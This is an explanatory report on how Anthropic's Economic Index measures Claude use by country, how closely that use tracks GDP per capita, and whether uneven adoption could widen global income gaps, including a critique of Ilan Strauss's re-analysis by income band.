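# Uneven AI Adoption Across Countries and the Inequality Warning in Anthropic's January 2026 Report

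## What did Anthropic report in January 2026, and what was the warning?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that sells a family of AI models called Claude. People type requests in ordinary language, and Claude answers questions, drafts and edits text, and writes computer code. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, one of its research teams studies how AI affects individuals, firms and economies.

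That team produces the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. For each country report discussed here, Anthropic drew a random sample of about a million Claude conversations from a single week, had Claude sort them by type of task, and published the totals without revealing any individual conversation. Because the Index uses what people actually typed, it doesn't depend on what they remember and choose to tell, as surveys do, but it covers only one company's product.

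The first Anthropic Economic Index release, on 10 February 2025, covered tasks and occupations but had no country figures (Anthropic, 2025). The third report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), first provided them in September 2025, with data for more than 150 countries and every US state. The fourth report, released in January 2026, drew the headlines about inequality, and two more have followed.

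| Published | Conversations from | What it added on countries |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Nothing |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Nothing |
| 15 September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | The first country figures |
| 15 January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | A second reading, plus how each country's use divides between work, coursework and personal purposes |
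| 24 March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | A third reading, with low-use countries slightly further behind |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled continuously | A survey of users, but no new figures in the main text on the gap in use |

The main new feature of the January report was five measures of a conversation, which Anthropic (2026) called economic primitives: how complex the task is, what skills it takes, whether it is for work, coursework or personal use, how much freedom the user gives the AI, and whether the AI succeeds. Much of the report concerns American jobs. The findings about rich and poor countries take up only part of one chapter, most of another and a few sentences of the conclusion.

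### Claude.ai and the API

People use Claude in two main ways. Claude.ai is a website and app where people chat with Claude, either free or by subscription. The API (application programming interface) lets developers and firms build Claude into their own software and pay by the amount of text it processes. For example, an insurer's system could send every incoming letter to Claude and file the summary without any employee opening a chat window.

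In the November 2025 sample, Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations and 74% of API traffic as work. Users gave Claude a whole task with little further input in about three quarters of API requests, compared with 45% of Claude.ai conversations.

All of the January report's country figures come from Claude.ai. Anthropic had released no country breakdown of traffic from automation built into firms' systems. That gap matters for anyone interested in national economies, because Appel and colleagues at Anthropic argued in September that such automation is likely to raise productivity across the economy more than people working with a chatbot will.

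### What the January report found about countries

Income throughout means GDP per capita, which is gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) divided by population. This gives a rough average income, but it doesn't show how evenly income is shared within a country.

The United States had the highest total use of Claude.ai in November 2025, followed by India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. India ranks high mostly because of its large population. To adjust for population, Anthropic compares a country's share of all Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people, which changes the ranking considerably. In the September data, India accounted for 7.2% of use, only about a quarter of what would be expected for its population. Singapore's use was more than four and a half times the expected level.

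After that adjustment, higher-income countries generally showed higher use of Claude, and Anthropic wrote in January that uneven adoption worldwide "remains well-explained by GDP per capita". This means that a country's income predicts its use of Claude fairly well, but it leaves open whether income is the cause. Anthropic noted that income and education might be standing in for other conditions. The September report lists several candidates, not all of which need go along with income: internet connections, the share of people in office jobs, regulation, awareness of Claude, and public trust in AI.

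The report also found that the gaps in use between countries held steady between August and November 2025. Anthropic saw "no evidence that low-use countries are catching up" and none that high-use countries were pulling away. Within the United States, however, low-use states gained on the rest over the same three months.

Steady gaps between countries don't necessarily mean that use stagnated in poorer ones. The measure is relative, so if every country doubled its use of Claude, no country's position would change. People in Nigeria or Indonesia may well have used Claude far more in November than in August, but their share of the world's use did not rise noticeably relative to their share of its population. The two one-week samples were also only three months apart, which is a short time in which to look for a trend.

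### The terms of the warning

The warning links differences in chatbot use to differences in living standards through labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. If a bookkeeper with AI help closes the accounts in three hours instead of six, her output per hour on that job doubles. Over the long run, a country's average income rises mainly through growth in output per hour, so a technology that raised output per hour in some countries and not in others would change their relative incomes.

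Economists call it convergence when the gaps between places shrink over time and divergence when they grow. They usually measure income gaps as ratios. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in one country and $6,000 in another, a tenfold gap. If both economies grow by 2% a year, the gap stays tenfold, although the difference in dollars gets bigger. Incomes converge only if the poorer country grows faster in percentage terms. If, in this invented example, AI added one percentage point a year to growth in the richer country for a decade and nothing in the poorer one, the gap would grow to about elevenfold. A modest yearly advantage has to last a long time to produce a large gap.

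The same two words also describe AI use, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. The American states were converging in their use of Claude, but nobody claimed that their incomes were converging as a result.

The fear that incomes will diverge has a well-known precedent. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), there was almost no income gap between the world's regions in 1800, and the industrial technologies of the following century created one. Appel and colleagues drew a similar comparison with electrification, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, which came with both modern economic growth and a large divergence in living standards. They also cited work by Kremer, Willis and You, who found that poorer countries had been catching up in recent decades, a trend that AI might reverse.

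### How Anthropic worded it

The most explicit version of the warning in the reports dates from September 2025, four months before the headlines. Appel and colleagues wrote that if "the productivity gains are larger for high-adoption economies", current patterns of use suggest that the benefits of AI "may concentrate in already-rich regions", which could increase global inequality and undo recent catching-up by poorer countries. The report's country data on who uses Claude support the claim about patterns of use, but nothing in the report tests the condition the warning depends on, that productivity gains are larger where use is higher.

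The January report is milder on this point. In its concluding remarks, Anthropic observed that use spreads more slowly between countries than within the United States, and that richer and poorer countries use Claude in different ways. Together, Anthropic wrote, "this raises questions about whether AI will narrow or widen international economic gaps". The report does not predict which will happen, and it allows for AI narrowing the gaps, a possibility the September sentence does not mention.

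The January report also warned that countries with more education may be better placed to benefit from AI, whatever their rate of adoption. Anthropic inferred this from its finding that the sophistication of Claude's answers closely tracks the sophistication of the requests, measured by the years of schooling a reader would need to understand each. If the inference is right, equal access to AI would not be enough to equalize its benefits, and the report concluded that poorer countries in particular would also need to develop people's skills. But a correlation between the sophistication of prompts and answers in conversations doesn't show an effect on national incomes.

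The word "divergence", as applied to the January report, comes from a Financial Times interview with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors. He said that if productivity gains appear in the places that adopt early, "you could see a divergence in living standards", a remark that the economist Ilan Strauss quotes in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*. McCrory's remark makes nearly the same point as the September sentence and starts with the same condition. The full warning is that people in rich countries are adopting AI earlier and more heavily, and that if the economic gains go to the places that adopt early, those countries will pull further ahead and living standards around the world could diverge.

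In September and January, Anthropic said little about why adopting AI early should matter if latecomers can sign up for the same product a year later. It offered a possible reason in March, when Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users. Anthropic suggested that if people learn to use AI well by using it, the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing", but acknowledged that early users might have been more skilled to begin with. In June, Anthropic (2026) focused instead on daily rhythms of use, what Claude produces, and users' expectations about their work.

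### Claude use, AI use and economic gain

The warning about national living standards is based on conversations on one website. It depends on two assumptions, that Claude use indicates overall AI use and that AI use indicates economic gain. Either assumption could be wrong even if the country figures are accurate.

Strauss (2026), in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT is the dominant consumer AI product outside China, so people in a country with little Claude use may be using other chatbots. In some countries Claude is not available at all. Anthropic tends to blur the distinction between Claude use and AI use. In its summary of the January findings, it wrote of "the geographic concentration of AI use" but cited as evidence the countries that lead in use of Claude.ai. The gap in AI use could be as wide as the gap in Claude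 use, or much narrower if people in poorer countries tend to choose other companies' free products. The Index cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it contains no data on other companies' chatbots.

Inferring economic gains from usage is even harder. A request from a student in Jakarta for help with an essay and a request from a consultant in Copenhagen for help with a client's budget each count as one conversation. The consultant's request may add to this year's economic output, while the student's will not, though it may build skills that matter later.

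In January 2026, Anthropic estimated an economic gain only for the United States. Using Claude's own estimates of the time it saves on each task, Anthropic calculated that widespread use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over the next decade. The figure fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for the tasks at which Claude fails. These are projections from estimated time savings, not measured increases in output. Anthropic made no such calculation for Denmark, India or any other country, so its estimates can't be used to compare gains between countries.

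Strauss put the objection more strongly. He wrote that Anthropic's report does not estimate AI's effects on productivity or growth at the country level, or model how gains might spread between countries, which leaves the claim of future divergence as "a hypothesis in search of evidence". His first point is slightly too sweeping, because the report includes a projection for the United States. But he is right about the comparison between richer and poorer countries, which the warning depends on.

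## How is a country's use of Claude measured?

Anthropic based its January country figures on a sample of a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. The sample came from the free version of Claude.ai and two individual subscriptions, Pro and Max; Anthropic does not list plans that employers buy for their whole staff. Anthropic then dropped conversations that its systems had flagged as possible safety violations. Its separate brief on India uses the same data and gives a global total of 975,160 conversations, so the exclusions seem to have removed only a small part of the sample.

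Each conversation counts once, so a two-line question about a recipe counts as much as an afternoon spent rewriting a thesis chapter.

### From conversations to countries

Anthropic works out where a conversation took place from the user's IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. Network operators assign these numbers in blocks, and specialist firms keep databases of roughly where each block is used. Anthropic buys this information from one such firm.

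An IP address shows where the connection is, which isn't always where the person lives. A Danish engineer who asks Claude a question from a hotel in Bangkok adds to Thailand's total. This hardly matters in large countries, but it could matter more in a small country like Luxembourg, where many workers commute in from France, Belgium and Germany. They can add to Luxembourg's total during the day, but they aren't counted in its population.

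Some connections give a false location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server that may be in another country. With anycast, servers in several places share one address. Traffic from hosting services comes from data centres and is often automated. Anthropic excludes all three kinds of traffic where its supplier recognises them. Otherwise, countries with many VPN servers would appear to use Claude more than they do.

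The filter also removes real people who use VPNs, so the figures will understate Claude use in countries where many residents use them, perhaps to get round censorship. If the supplier fails to recognise a VPN, the conversation counts towards the wrong country. Abusive traffic can also distort the figures, and Anthropic left out the Seychelles for that reason.

### Minimum numbers

Anthropic applies two minimums to the country data, for different reasons. The first protects privacy. Anthropic withholds figures for any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 separate accounts, whether the group is a whole country or a combination such as one country and one task. If a country has 60 conversations in the sample and 9 are about tax returns, Anthropic can publish the country's total but not the tax return figure.

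The other minimum is for statistical reliability: Anthropic's country charts and rankings include only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. Chance has a larger relative effect on small counts. If conversations were independent of one another, the margin of error would be about 14% either way for a count of 200 and about 50% for a count of 15. The real margins are wider, because a single heavy user can account for several conversations. Chance hardly affects the figure for the United States, which had about 208,000 conversations in the August sample.

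In November, 116 countries passed the 200 mark. A country can fall short because it has few people or because they use Claude very little. In September, Appel and colleagues plotted use against income under the same rule. Their chart has no point for Iceland, which is rich but tiny, or for Chad, Niger, Malawi and Burundi, which are poor and far more populous. So the charts are missing some of the countries where use is lowest.

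Appel and colleagues also listed 25 countries and territories, including Tonga and Samoa, with no conversations in the August sample. They noted that people there may still use Claude. A random sample of a million conversations can easily miss a place with only a handful of users.

### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Anthropic calls its adjustment for population the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

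**AUI = country's share of Claude.ai conversations ÷ country's share of working-age population**

Working age means 15 to 64. For the September dataset, Anthropic took population figures from the World Bank and added a separate source for Taiwan, which the World Bank leaves out. Some territories, such as French Guiana, have no score because Anthropic had no suitable population figure for them.

A hypothetical country with 0.5% of the working-age population and 1.05% of the conversations would have an AUI of 1.05 ÷ 0.5, or 2.1. In a sample of a million conversations, 10,500 would come from that country, compared with the 5,000 expected from its share of the working-age population. Anthropic reported the same score for Denmark in January, although Denmark's shares of population and conversations are both much smaller.

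Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the score means. If a country has *c* of the *C* conversations in the sample and *p* of the *P* working-age people, then

**AUI = (c ÷ C) ÷ (p ÷ P) = (c ÷ p) ÷ (C ÷ P)**

A country's score is its number of Claude conversations per working-age person, divided by the average for everyone in the calculation. A score of 2.1 therefore means 2.1 times the average rate of use. The score doesn't measure what proportion of people use Claude.

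India is second only to the United States in total use but scores far below 1. In November it had 5.8% of all conversations, but Anthropic ranked it 101st of the 116 countries for use per working-age person. Its position was similar in February 2026, when it scored 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026).

A national average also hides differences within a country. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi produced just over half of India's Claude conversations in November, which Anthropic linked to the location of the country's technology industry.

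### Whose average is it?

Anthropic describes the population base as the world's working-age population, but its published numbers imply a smaller one. In the September report, India had 7.2% of use and a score of 0.27. Dividing the first figure by the second gives India about 27% of the base, but India has a little under a fifth of the world's working-age population. The same calculation for the United States, with 21.6% of use and a score of 3.62, gives 6%, but its true share is about 4%.

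Both results are too high by a factor of about 1.4, which is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's population total excluded China and the other countries where Claude isn't available. A score of 1 would then be the average for the countries where people can use Claude, not for the world.

This affects the scores but not the ratios between countries, so the ratios are safer to quote. Adding the missing populations to the base would multiply every score by the same amount, raising India's from 0.27 to nearly 0.4. Either way, the September figures imply about 13 times as many conversations per working-age person in the United States as in India.

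### Falling scores and growing use

Because the AUI is built from shares, a country's score can fall while its people use Claude more. In this invented example, the country has 2% of the working-age population throughout:

| | Earlier week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The country's conversations | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Its share of conversations | 2% | 1.5% |
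| Its AUI | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The country's use grew by half, but use overall doubled, so its score fell by a quarter. Weighted by population, the scores always average 1, so if some countries' scores rise, others have to fall.

India's share of conversations fell from 7.2% in August 2025 to 5.8% in November. Indians would still have been using Claude.ai more than before if its total use grew by more than about a quarter over those three months. The samples don't show whether it did, because Anthropic drew about a million conversations each time. Denmark's score also fell, from 2.31 to 2.1, which doesn't necessarily mean that Danes used Claude less.

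The choice of week can also matter. Schools and universities in much of Europe and North America are on holiday in early August but in session in mid-November. About a fifth of Claude.ai conversations in November were for coursework, so the school calendar alone could move some countries' shares up or down a little.

### Claude's share of the chatbot market

How well the AUI indicates AI use in general depends on Claude's share of the market:

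**Claude use per person = AI use per person × Claude's share of AI use**

Two countries with equal populations and the same number of chatbot conversations can have different AUIs if Claude's market share differs between them. If Claude has 5% of the market in one and 1% in the other, the first country's AUI will be five times as high.

Claude's market share probably varies from country to country, and price, language and marketing could all affect it. Strauss's *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* mentions both ChatGPT and local tools as possible rivals. If Claude's share were about the same everywhere, the AUI would be a good guide to differences in AI use. The AUI exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries if Claude's share is higher in rich ones, and understates it if the share is higher in poor ones. Anthropic's data can't show which of these is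 the case.

### Firms and software built on Claude

The country figures also leave out the API, for which Anthropic's *Data Documentation* lists only worldwide totals. If a Polish bank uses Claude through the API to sort customer complaints, that work doesn't count toward Poland's score. The same is true if a programmer in Warsaw uses another company's coding tool built on the API.

Strauss notes that economists see investment by firms as the main way innovations enter an economy. A country could have few people chatting on Claude.ai but many firms with Claude in their systems, or the reverse.

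Sorting API traffic by IP address wouldn't fully solve the problem of assigning use to countries, because the requests come from firms' servers, which may be in a different country from the firm, its staff and its customers. An Indian company might run software for an American client on servers in Ireland, and it isn't obvious which of the three countries that use should count towards.

### Conversations and users

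A high AUI could mean that many people use Claude occasionally or that a few use it heavily. A thousand people who each start one conversation a week count the same as fifty people who each start twenty. The difference may matter for productivity, which could depend on whether the tool has spread widely or become part of a few people's daily work.

Anthropic acknowledges that one person can appear in the sample several times, but says that in its past work, sampling conversations at random and sampling them by user gave broadly similar results. This is somewhat reassuring about the overall picture, but the AUI still isn't a count of users.

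Subscriptions could widen the gap in conversations between countries. Paying customers can send Claude more messages than free users can, and a subscription is a larger expense relative to income in Lagos than in Copenhagen. If subscribers are more common in rich countries, the gap in conversations will be larger than the gap in the number of people who use Claude.

### Where Claude is not available

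Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists the supported countries. As of April 2026, the main absences were:

- in Asia and the Middle East: China, Hong Kong, North Korea, Myanmar, Afghanistan, Iran, Syria and Yemen
- in Europe: Russia and Belarus
- in Africa: Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Libya, Somalia and Mali
- in Latin America: Cuba and Venezuela

Claude is also unavailable in Crimea and in the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions of Ukraine.

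More than a quarter of the world's people live in these places, well over half of them in China. As Strauss noted in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, China isn't in Anthropic's dataset, so Anthropic's descriptions of use "around the world" leave it out. Several of the other absent countries are among the poorest in the world, so the data also omit some of the people whom the warning concerns most.

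People in countries without Claude may still have access to other AI tools. *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, published by OpenAI, includes Afghanistan, for example, where Claude is unavailable. Anthropic's maps show countries without Claude in grey, separate from countries where use is low, and anyone who reuses the data needs to keep that distinction. China's figure is missing because of Anthropic's sales policy, so treating it as zero would wrongly suggest that Chinese people aren't interested in AI.

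Firms from restricted countries were also still reaching Anthropic's services through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to the company's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for the restrictions. If staff at a Chinese company's Singapore office used Claude.ai, their conversations would have counted towards Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This was between the August and November samples, so the new rule could account for part of any change in the scores of countries that host many such subsidiaries.

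## Which countries use Claude most, and how closely does use follow income?

### Total use and use per person

The top five countries by total Claude.ai use in November 2025 were the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The first two places look secure. *Adopting Innovative Technologies in Israel* (Zilber, Matania and Sommer, 2026) puts the American share of conversations at 22.2% in February 2026 and India's at 6.2%. The lower places change more easily. Anthropic ranked Brazil third in August 2025, with Japan and South Korea close behind, but by November Brazil had dropped out of the top five.

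Total use is a poor guide to use per person. Japan ranked third in total use in November, even though its use per person was less than half that of the United States. Israel had the highest use per person in the world but accounted for only 0.79% of conversations.

The ranking per person uses the AUI, on which 1 is the average. These are some of the scores for November 2025:

| AUI | Countries |
|---|---|
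| Above 3 | Israel 4.90, Singapore 4.19, United States 3.69, Australia 3.27, Switzerland 3.21, Canada 3.15, South Korea 3.12 |
| 2 to 3 | France 2.66, United Kingdom 2.59, Norway 2.43, Ireland 2.39, Denmark 2.1 |
| 1 to 2 | Japan 1.59, Poland 1.41, Greece 1.21 |
| 0.4 to 1 | Brazil 0.70, Indonesia 0.48, Mexico 0.44 |
| Below 0.4 | Senegal 0.27, Nigeria 0.23, India 0.22, Angola 0.05, Tanzania 0.03 |

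Denmark's score is from Anthropic's January report. Most of the others come from Rozumny's *Claude AI Usage by Country*, and a second list with the same title, *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026), adds Nigeria, Senegal and Angola. Both lists draw on Anthropic's data, and two checks support them. Zilber and colleagues also got 4.90 for Israel when they calculated its score from the released dataset, and India's score is consistent with the 5.8% of conversations that Anthropic reported for it. However, the lists disagree about Madagascar (0.07 in one and 0.13 in the other), so the lowest scores should be treated with some caution.

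Per working-age person, the United States had about 17 conversations for every one in India. For Tanzania, the ratio is between about 105 and 148 to one. The range is wide because Tanzania's score of 0.03 is rounded and could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035.

Singapore's high rank owes something to its being a city. Other countries' averages include farming regions and small towns, where people probably use Claude less. The fairer comparison might be with other cities, and there Singapore doesn't stand out as much. In August 2025, use per person in Washington, D.C., was 3.8 times the American average, according to Anthropic, and the American average was itself 3.62 on the international scale. Multiplying the two gives nearly 14, about three times Singapore's score at the time. (Washington's figure may be inflated by commuters, like Luxembourg's.)

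The order at the top also changes from one sample to the next. In August 2025, Anthropic listed Israel first at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6, Australia and New Zealand at 4.1 and South Korea at 3.7. By February 2026, Singapore had passed Israel, by 5.53 to 5.20, and Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia followed, according to Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026). Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia led the June edition, with more than six times the use its population would predict. That result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Anthropic had switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling.

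Countries move much less between the top and the bottom, and no low-income country has come close to the top group. In August, Anthropic's *Economic Index* gave Indonesia a score of 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, and all three were still below 0.5 in November.

### How much use rises with income

To measure the link with income, Anthropic plotted each country's AUI against its GDP per capita, with both on logarithmic scales. On such a scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from $2,000 to $4,000 is as long as the step from $40,000 to $80,000. That suits a comparison in which both incomes and scores vary a hundredfold or so. A regression then finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

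**ln(AUI) = a + b × ln(GDP per capita)**

The constant *a* sets the height of the line. The slope *b* is an elasticity, the percentage difference in use that goes with a 1% difference in income. Anthropic estimated *b* at 0.7 in January, the same as in September.

The predicted ratio of Claude use between two countries is the ratio of their incomes raised to the power of 0.7. If one country is twice as rich as another, the line predicts that its people will use Claude about 1.6 times as much (2^0.7 is 1.62). The prediction is about five times as much for a country ten times as rich, and about fifteen times as much for one fifty times as rich.

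Predicted use therefore rises more slowly than income, so poorer countries use Claude more relative to the size of their economies, even though they use it less per person. A country with ten times more income per person than another has only five times the use per person, and so half as many Claude conversations for each dollar of output.

R², unlike the slope, measures how closely countries keep to the line. It is the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression accounts for, from 0% for no relationship to 100% if every point lies exactly on the line. Strauss reran the regression for *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and got an R² of 71% for August. Given that figure, Anthropic's phrase "well-explained" seems fair for the full set of countries.

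Anthropic found in September that among American states, 1% higher income went with 1.8% higher Claude use, a much steeper slope than among countries. But the states were scattered more widely around their trend line, so income predicted a state's use less accurately than a country's.

The true slope among countries may be a little steeper than 0.7, because only countries with at least 200 conversations are included. Among poor countries of a given size, this rule keeps those that use Claude more than their income predicts and drops those that use it less. This raises the poor end of the line, which makes the line flatter.

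### Does the same line fit every country?

On 21 January 2026, six days after Anthropic's report came out, Strauss posted a re-analysis, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*. He works at the AI Disclosures Project, and he objected to fitting a single line to the whole world. This assumes that an extra 1% of income goes with the same extra use in Mozambique as in Norway, whatever their culture, infrastructure or government policy. He called his alternative hypothesis "speculative": perhaps the relationship depends on how developed a country already is. (He also compared growth in use between groups of countries and criticised the Financial Times headline.)

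Strauss sorted the countries into three bands of equal size by income and fitted a separate line to each. For November 2025, he found:

| Band | Countries | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 39 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Middle income, with the Seychelles | 38 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 7% |
| Middle income, without the Seychelles | 37 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 17% |
| High income | 39 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 33% |
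| All countries | 116 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 56% |

The standard error measures how far the estimated slope could easily be from the true slope by chance. As a rule of thumb, the true slope is probably within two standard errors of the estimate.

Strauss concluded that income is a weak predictor of Claude use among middle-income countries. He thought countries like Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia could raise their use of AI without waiting to get richer, through education, digital infrastructure, English proficiency and regulation.

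#### The Seychelles

In the November data, the Seychelles scored many times higher than any comparable country. Strauss suspected VPN or proxy traffic and wrote that Anthropic should have removed the country, but Anthropic had already left it out of every geographic analysis, according to a note in the January report.

The row without the Seychelles is therefore the one to compare with Anthropic's result. Its slope is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.011. If income and use were unrelated, a slope this far from zero would turn up by chance only about once in 90 tries. This contradicts Strauss's claim in his summary that the fit is "non-existent" for middle-income countries. He also cites the row with the Seychelles there, where the slope is not significant.

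His November figure for all countries seems to include the Seychelles too, because the three bands add up to 116 countries only if it is counted. The R² of 56% is therefore probably too low, and the apparent drop from 71% in August may be due more to one small country than to any change in the relationship between income and use.

#### Why the fit is worse within a band

Splitting countries by income lowers R², even if one line fits them all equally well, because income varies less within each group. Similarly, age predicts height well across a whole school but poorly within a single class. The children in that class grow the same way as the others, but they are all about the same age, so other causes account for more of the differences in their height.

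The size of this effect can be estimated from the August result, in which 71 of every 100 units of variation in use go with income and 29 do not. If incomes were spread evenly along the logarithmic scale and countries were split into thirds by income, each third would cover a third of the range. Variance depends on the square of distance, so each third would have a ninth of the variance in income. The variation in use that goes with income would fall from 71 units to about 8, while the other 29 units would remain. R² within each third would then be 8 ÷ 37, or about 21%.

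If incomes bunch in the middle, as in a bell curve, the variance within the middle third is only about a sixteenth of the overall variance, and the same calculation gives about 13%. The figure for each outer third would be around 40%, because incomes there are more spread out.

Strauss found an R² of 14% for the middle-income band in August and 17% in November. If a single line applied to every country, we would expect about these values, and also the better fit he found in the low-income band. The drop in R², the most quoted part of his re-analysis, is therefore not evidence that middle-income countries are different.

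#### Is the slope of 0.44 really lower?

The slope is a better test, because narrowing the range of incomes makes a slope less precise but doesn't lower it. The estimate of 0.44 is well below 0.7. If it were right, a middle-income country with twice the income of another would have about 36% more use on average, instead of 62%.

But with only 37 countries, the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. Two standard errors either way give a range from 0.12 to 0.76, which includes 0.7. Strauss got 0.44 in August as well and took this as a sign that the result is stable, which is some reassurance that the number isn't an accident of one week's sample. However, the two samples are only three months apart and cover almost the same countries with almost the same incomes, so if those countries happen to be unusual, they would be unusual both times.

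Strauss also tried partial pooling, which gives each band its own slope but pulls the slopes towards a common value, more strongly when the evidence for a difference is weak. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, he reported that this widened the plausible range for the overall slope from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74. He stressed that the wider range includes 0.44, but it also includes 0.7. He wrote in his blog post that the pooling "was very strong", which usually means the data contain little evidence of differences between groups.

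He also claims that middle-income countries use AI "beyond what their wealth would predict", but a flatter line doesn't show that. The slope measures how steeply use rises with income within the band, and a line with a slope of 0.44 could run above the worldwide line, below it or across it. To support the claim, he would need to show that most of these countries lie above the worldwide line.

Most people also live outside his middle band, which runs from South Africa, with a GDP of $9,273 per working-age person, to Poland, with $38,209. The band leaves out three of the world's four most populous countries, because India and Indonesia fall in the low band and China isn't in the data.

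#### What remains of the finding

Strauss is still right that income is a poor guide to how much one middle-income country will use Claude compared with another. With a slope of 0.44, the line predicts about 1.9 times as much use per person in Poland, at the top of the income band, as in South Africa, at the bottom. If incomes are spread fairly evenly between the two, his figures imply that a typical country's actual use differs from the prediction by a factor of about 1.5, up or down. That error is nearly as large as the predicted difference between Poland and South Africa.

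Mexico has a higher income per person than Brazil, but Brazil's November usage score was about 1.6 times Mexico's. The worldwide trend line between income and use can't explain this gap, because it predicts higher use in Mexico.

Income explains much of the difference in Claude use between a poor country and a rich one, such as Nigeria and Norway, but little of the difference between countries with similar incomes, such as Mexico and Brazil. Anthropic's phrase "well-explained by GDP per capita" is accurate for comparisons between rich and poor countries, but it is easy to misread as applying to countries with similar incomes.

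### Countries far from the line

Israel is the clearest exception. Strauss calculated from the August data that it used Claude about three times as much as its income would predict. Israel still ranked first in November, but its score had fallen from 7.00 to 4.90, so the excess was probably smaller. Zilber and colleagues attribute Israel's position to an educated and multilingual population, a large technology sector and a cultural willingness to try new tools. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others.

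The Gulf states, by contrast, use Claude less than their wealth predicts. Strauss found that removing the most extreme countries changed the worldwide slope by only about 5%, so Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 depends little on them.

Income doesn't explain some differences between countries. Japan and South Korea have similar incomes per person, but South Korea's November score was about twice Japan's. Ireland's GDP per capita is around three times South Korea's, so the line predicts about twice as much use in Ireland, but Ireland had about a quarter less. This may be partly because Irish GDP includes large profits that foreign multinationals book there, so it overstates the income of Irish people.

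India, despite its very low score, is not an exception. Anthropic found its use per person consistent with what its income would predict.

### What income may stand in for

The link between income and Claude use is a correlation. Claude did not cause rich countries' high incomes, which existed long before Anthropic did. But their high use of Claude could easily come from conditions that tend to go with income, such as good internet connections, schooling, office jobs and the ability to pay for a subscription.

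The type of work people do probably helps explain why richer countries use Claude more. Claude is most useful for writing, analysis and programming, and richer countries have more jobs that consist of these tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimated how far the tasks in each country's jobs could be delegated to AI. Across 101 countries, the correlation between this estimate and Claude use per working-age person was 0.86. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for about 74% of the variation in use (0.86 squared), about as much as income does.

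The study also found no sign that middle-income countries use Claude less than their mix of jobs would allow. Their gap relative to high-income countries was 0.06 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Low-income countries clearly differed, but in the opposite direction. Their use of Claude trailed that of high-income countries by less than their mix of jobs did. The study warns that Anthropic's models rated which tasks AI can take over, so the ratings and the usage data may partly reflect a shared view of what those models are good at.

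The effect of jobs is hard to separate from the effect of income because the two are closely related. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measured how much of each country's work is exposed to AI, and one of its measures had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of GDP per capita. After the study controlled for income, internet use and region, the correlations between exposure and Claude use per person were slightly negative, at -0.16 and -0.12.

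The mix of jobs may make no difference once income is known, or controlling for income may have also removed nearly all the useful information about jobs. A comparison of a hundred or so countries can't really show which is true.

Comparing regions within a country is more helpful, because they share a currency and national laws, and Claude is available in all of them at the same price. In the United States, Anthropic found that a 1% higher share of computer and mathematical workers in a state was associated with 0.36% more use per person. This share accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states.

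In Australia, Anthropic found no link between income and use across the eight states and territories:

| State or territory | Output per person | AUI within Australia |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Slightly below average | 1.20 |
| Victoria | Slightly below average | 1.19 |
| Western Australia | Highest of the states | 0.68 |
| Northern Territory | High | 0.12 |

Western Australia's economy relies heavily on mining, which produces a lot of output with relatively few office workers. New South Wales and Victoria have more people in finance, professional services and technology. Anthropic acknowledged that eight regions are too few to prove anything. Still, the pattern suggests an explanation for the Gulf states, where oil and gas raise GDP per capita without creating many jobs that involve writing or programming.

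The evidence on education is less clear. Anthropic found that countries where users write more sophisticated prompts also tend to use Claude more. But prompts only reflect the education of people who already use Claude, which may differ a lot from that of the whole population. In a poor country where only graduates use Claude, prompts could look highly educated even though few people have been to university. And among American states, the link disappeared once Anthropic accounted for income and other features of the conversations.

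Rozumny suggested English proficiency as another factor. It may help, but it can't be the main one, because South Korea, Switzerland and France all had higher scores in November than the United Kingdom, and Nigeria, where English is the official language, scored 0.23.

These explanations call for different policies. If price is the main obstacle, cheaper subscriptions would raise use in poorer countries fairly quickly. If the main obstacle is poor internet access, better networks would do the same. But if use is low mainly because few people work at desks, neither would help much until the economy changed.

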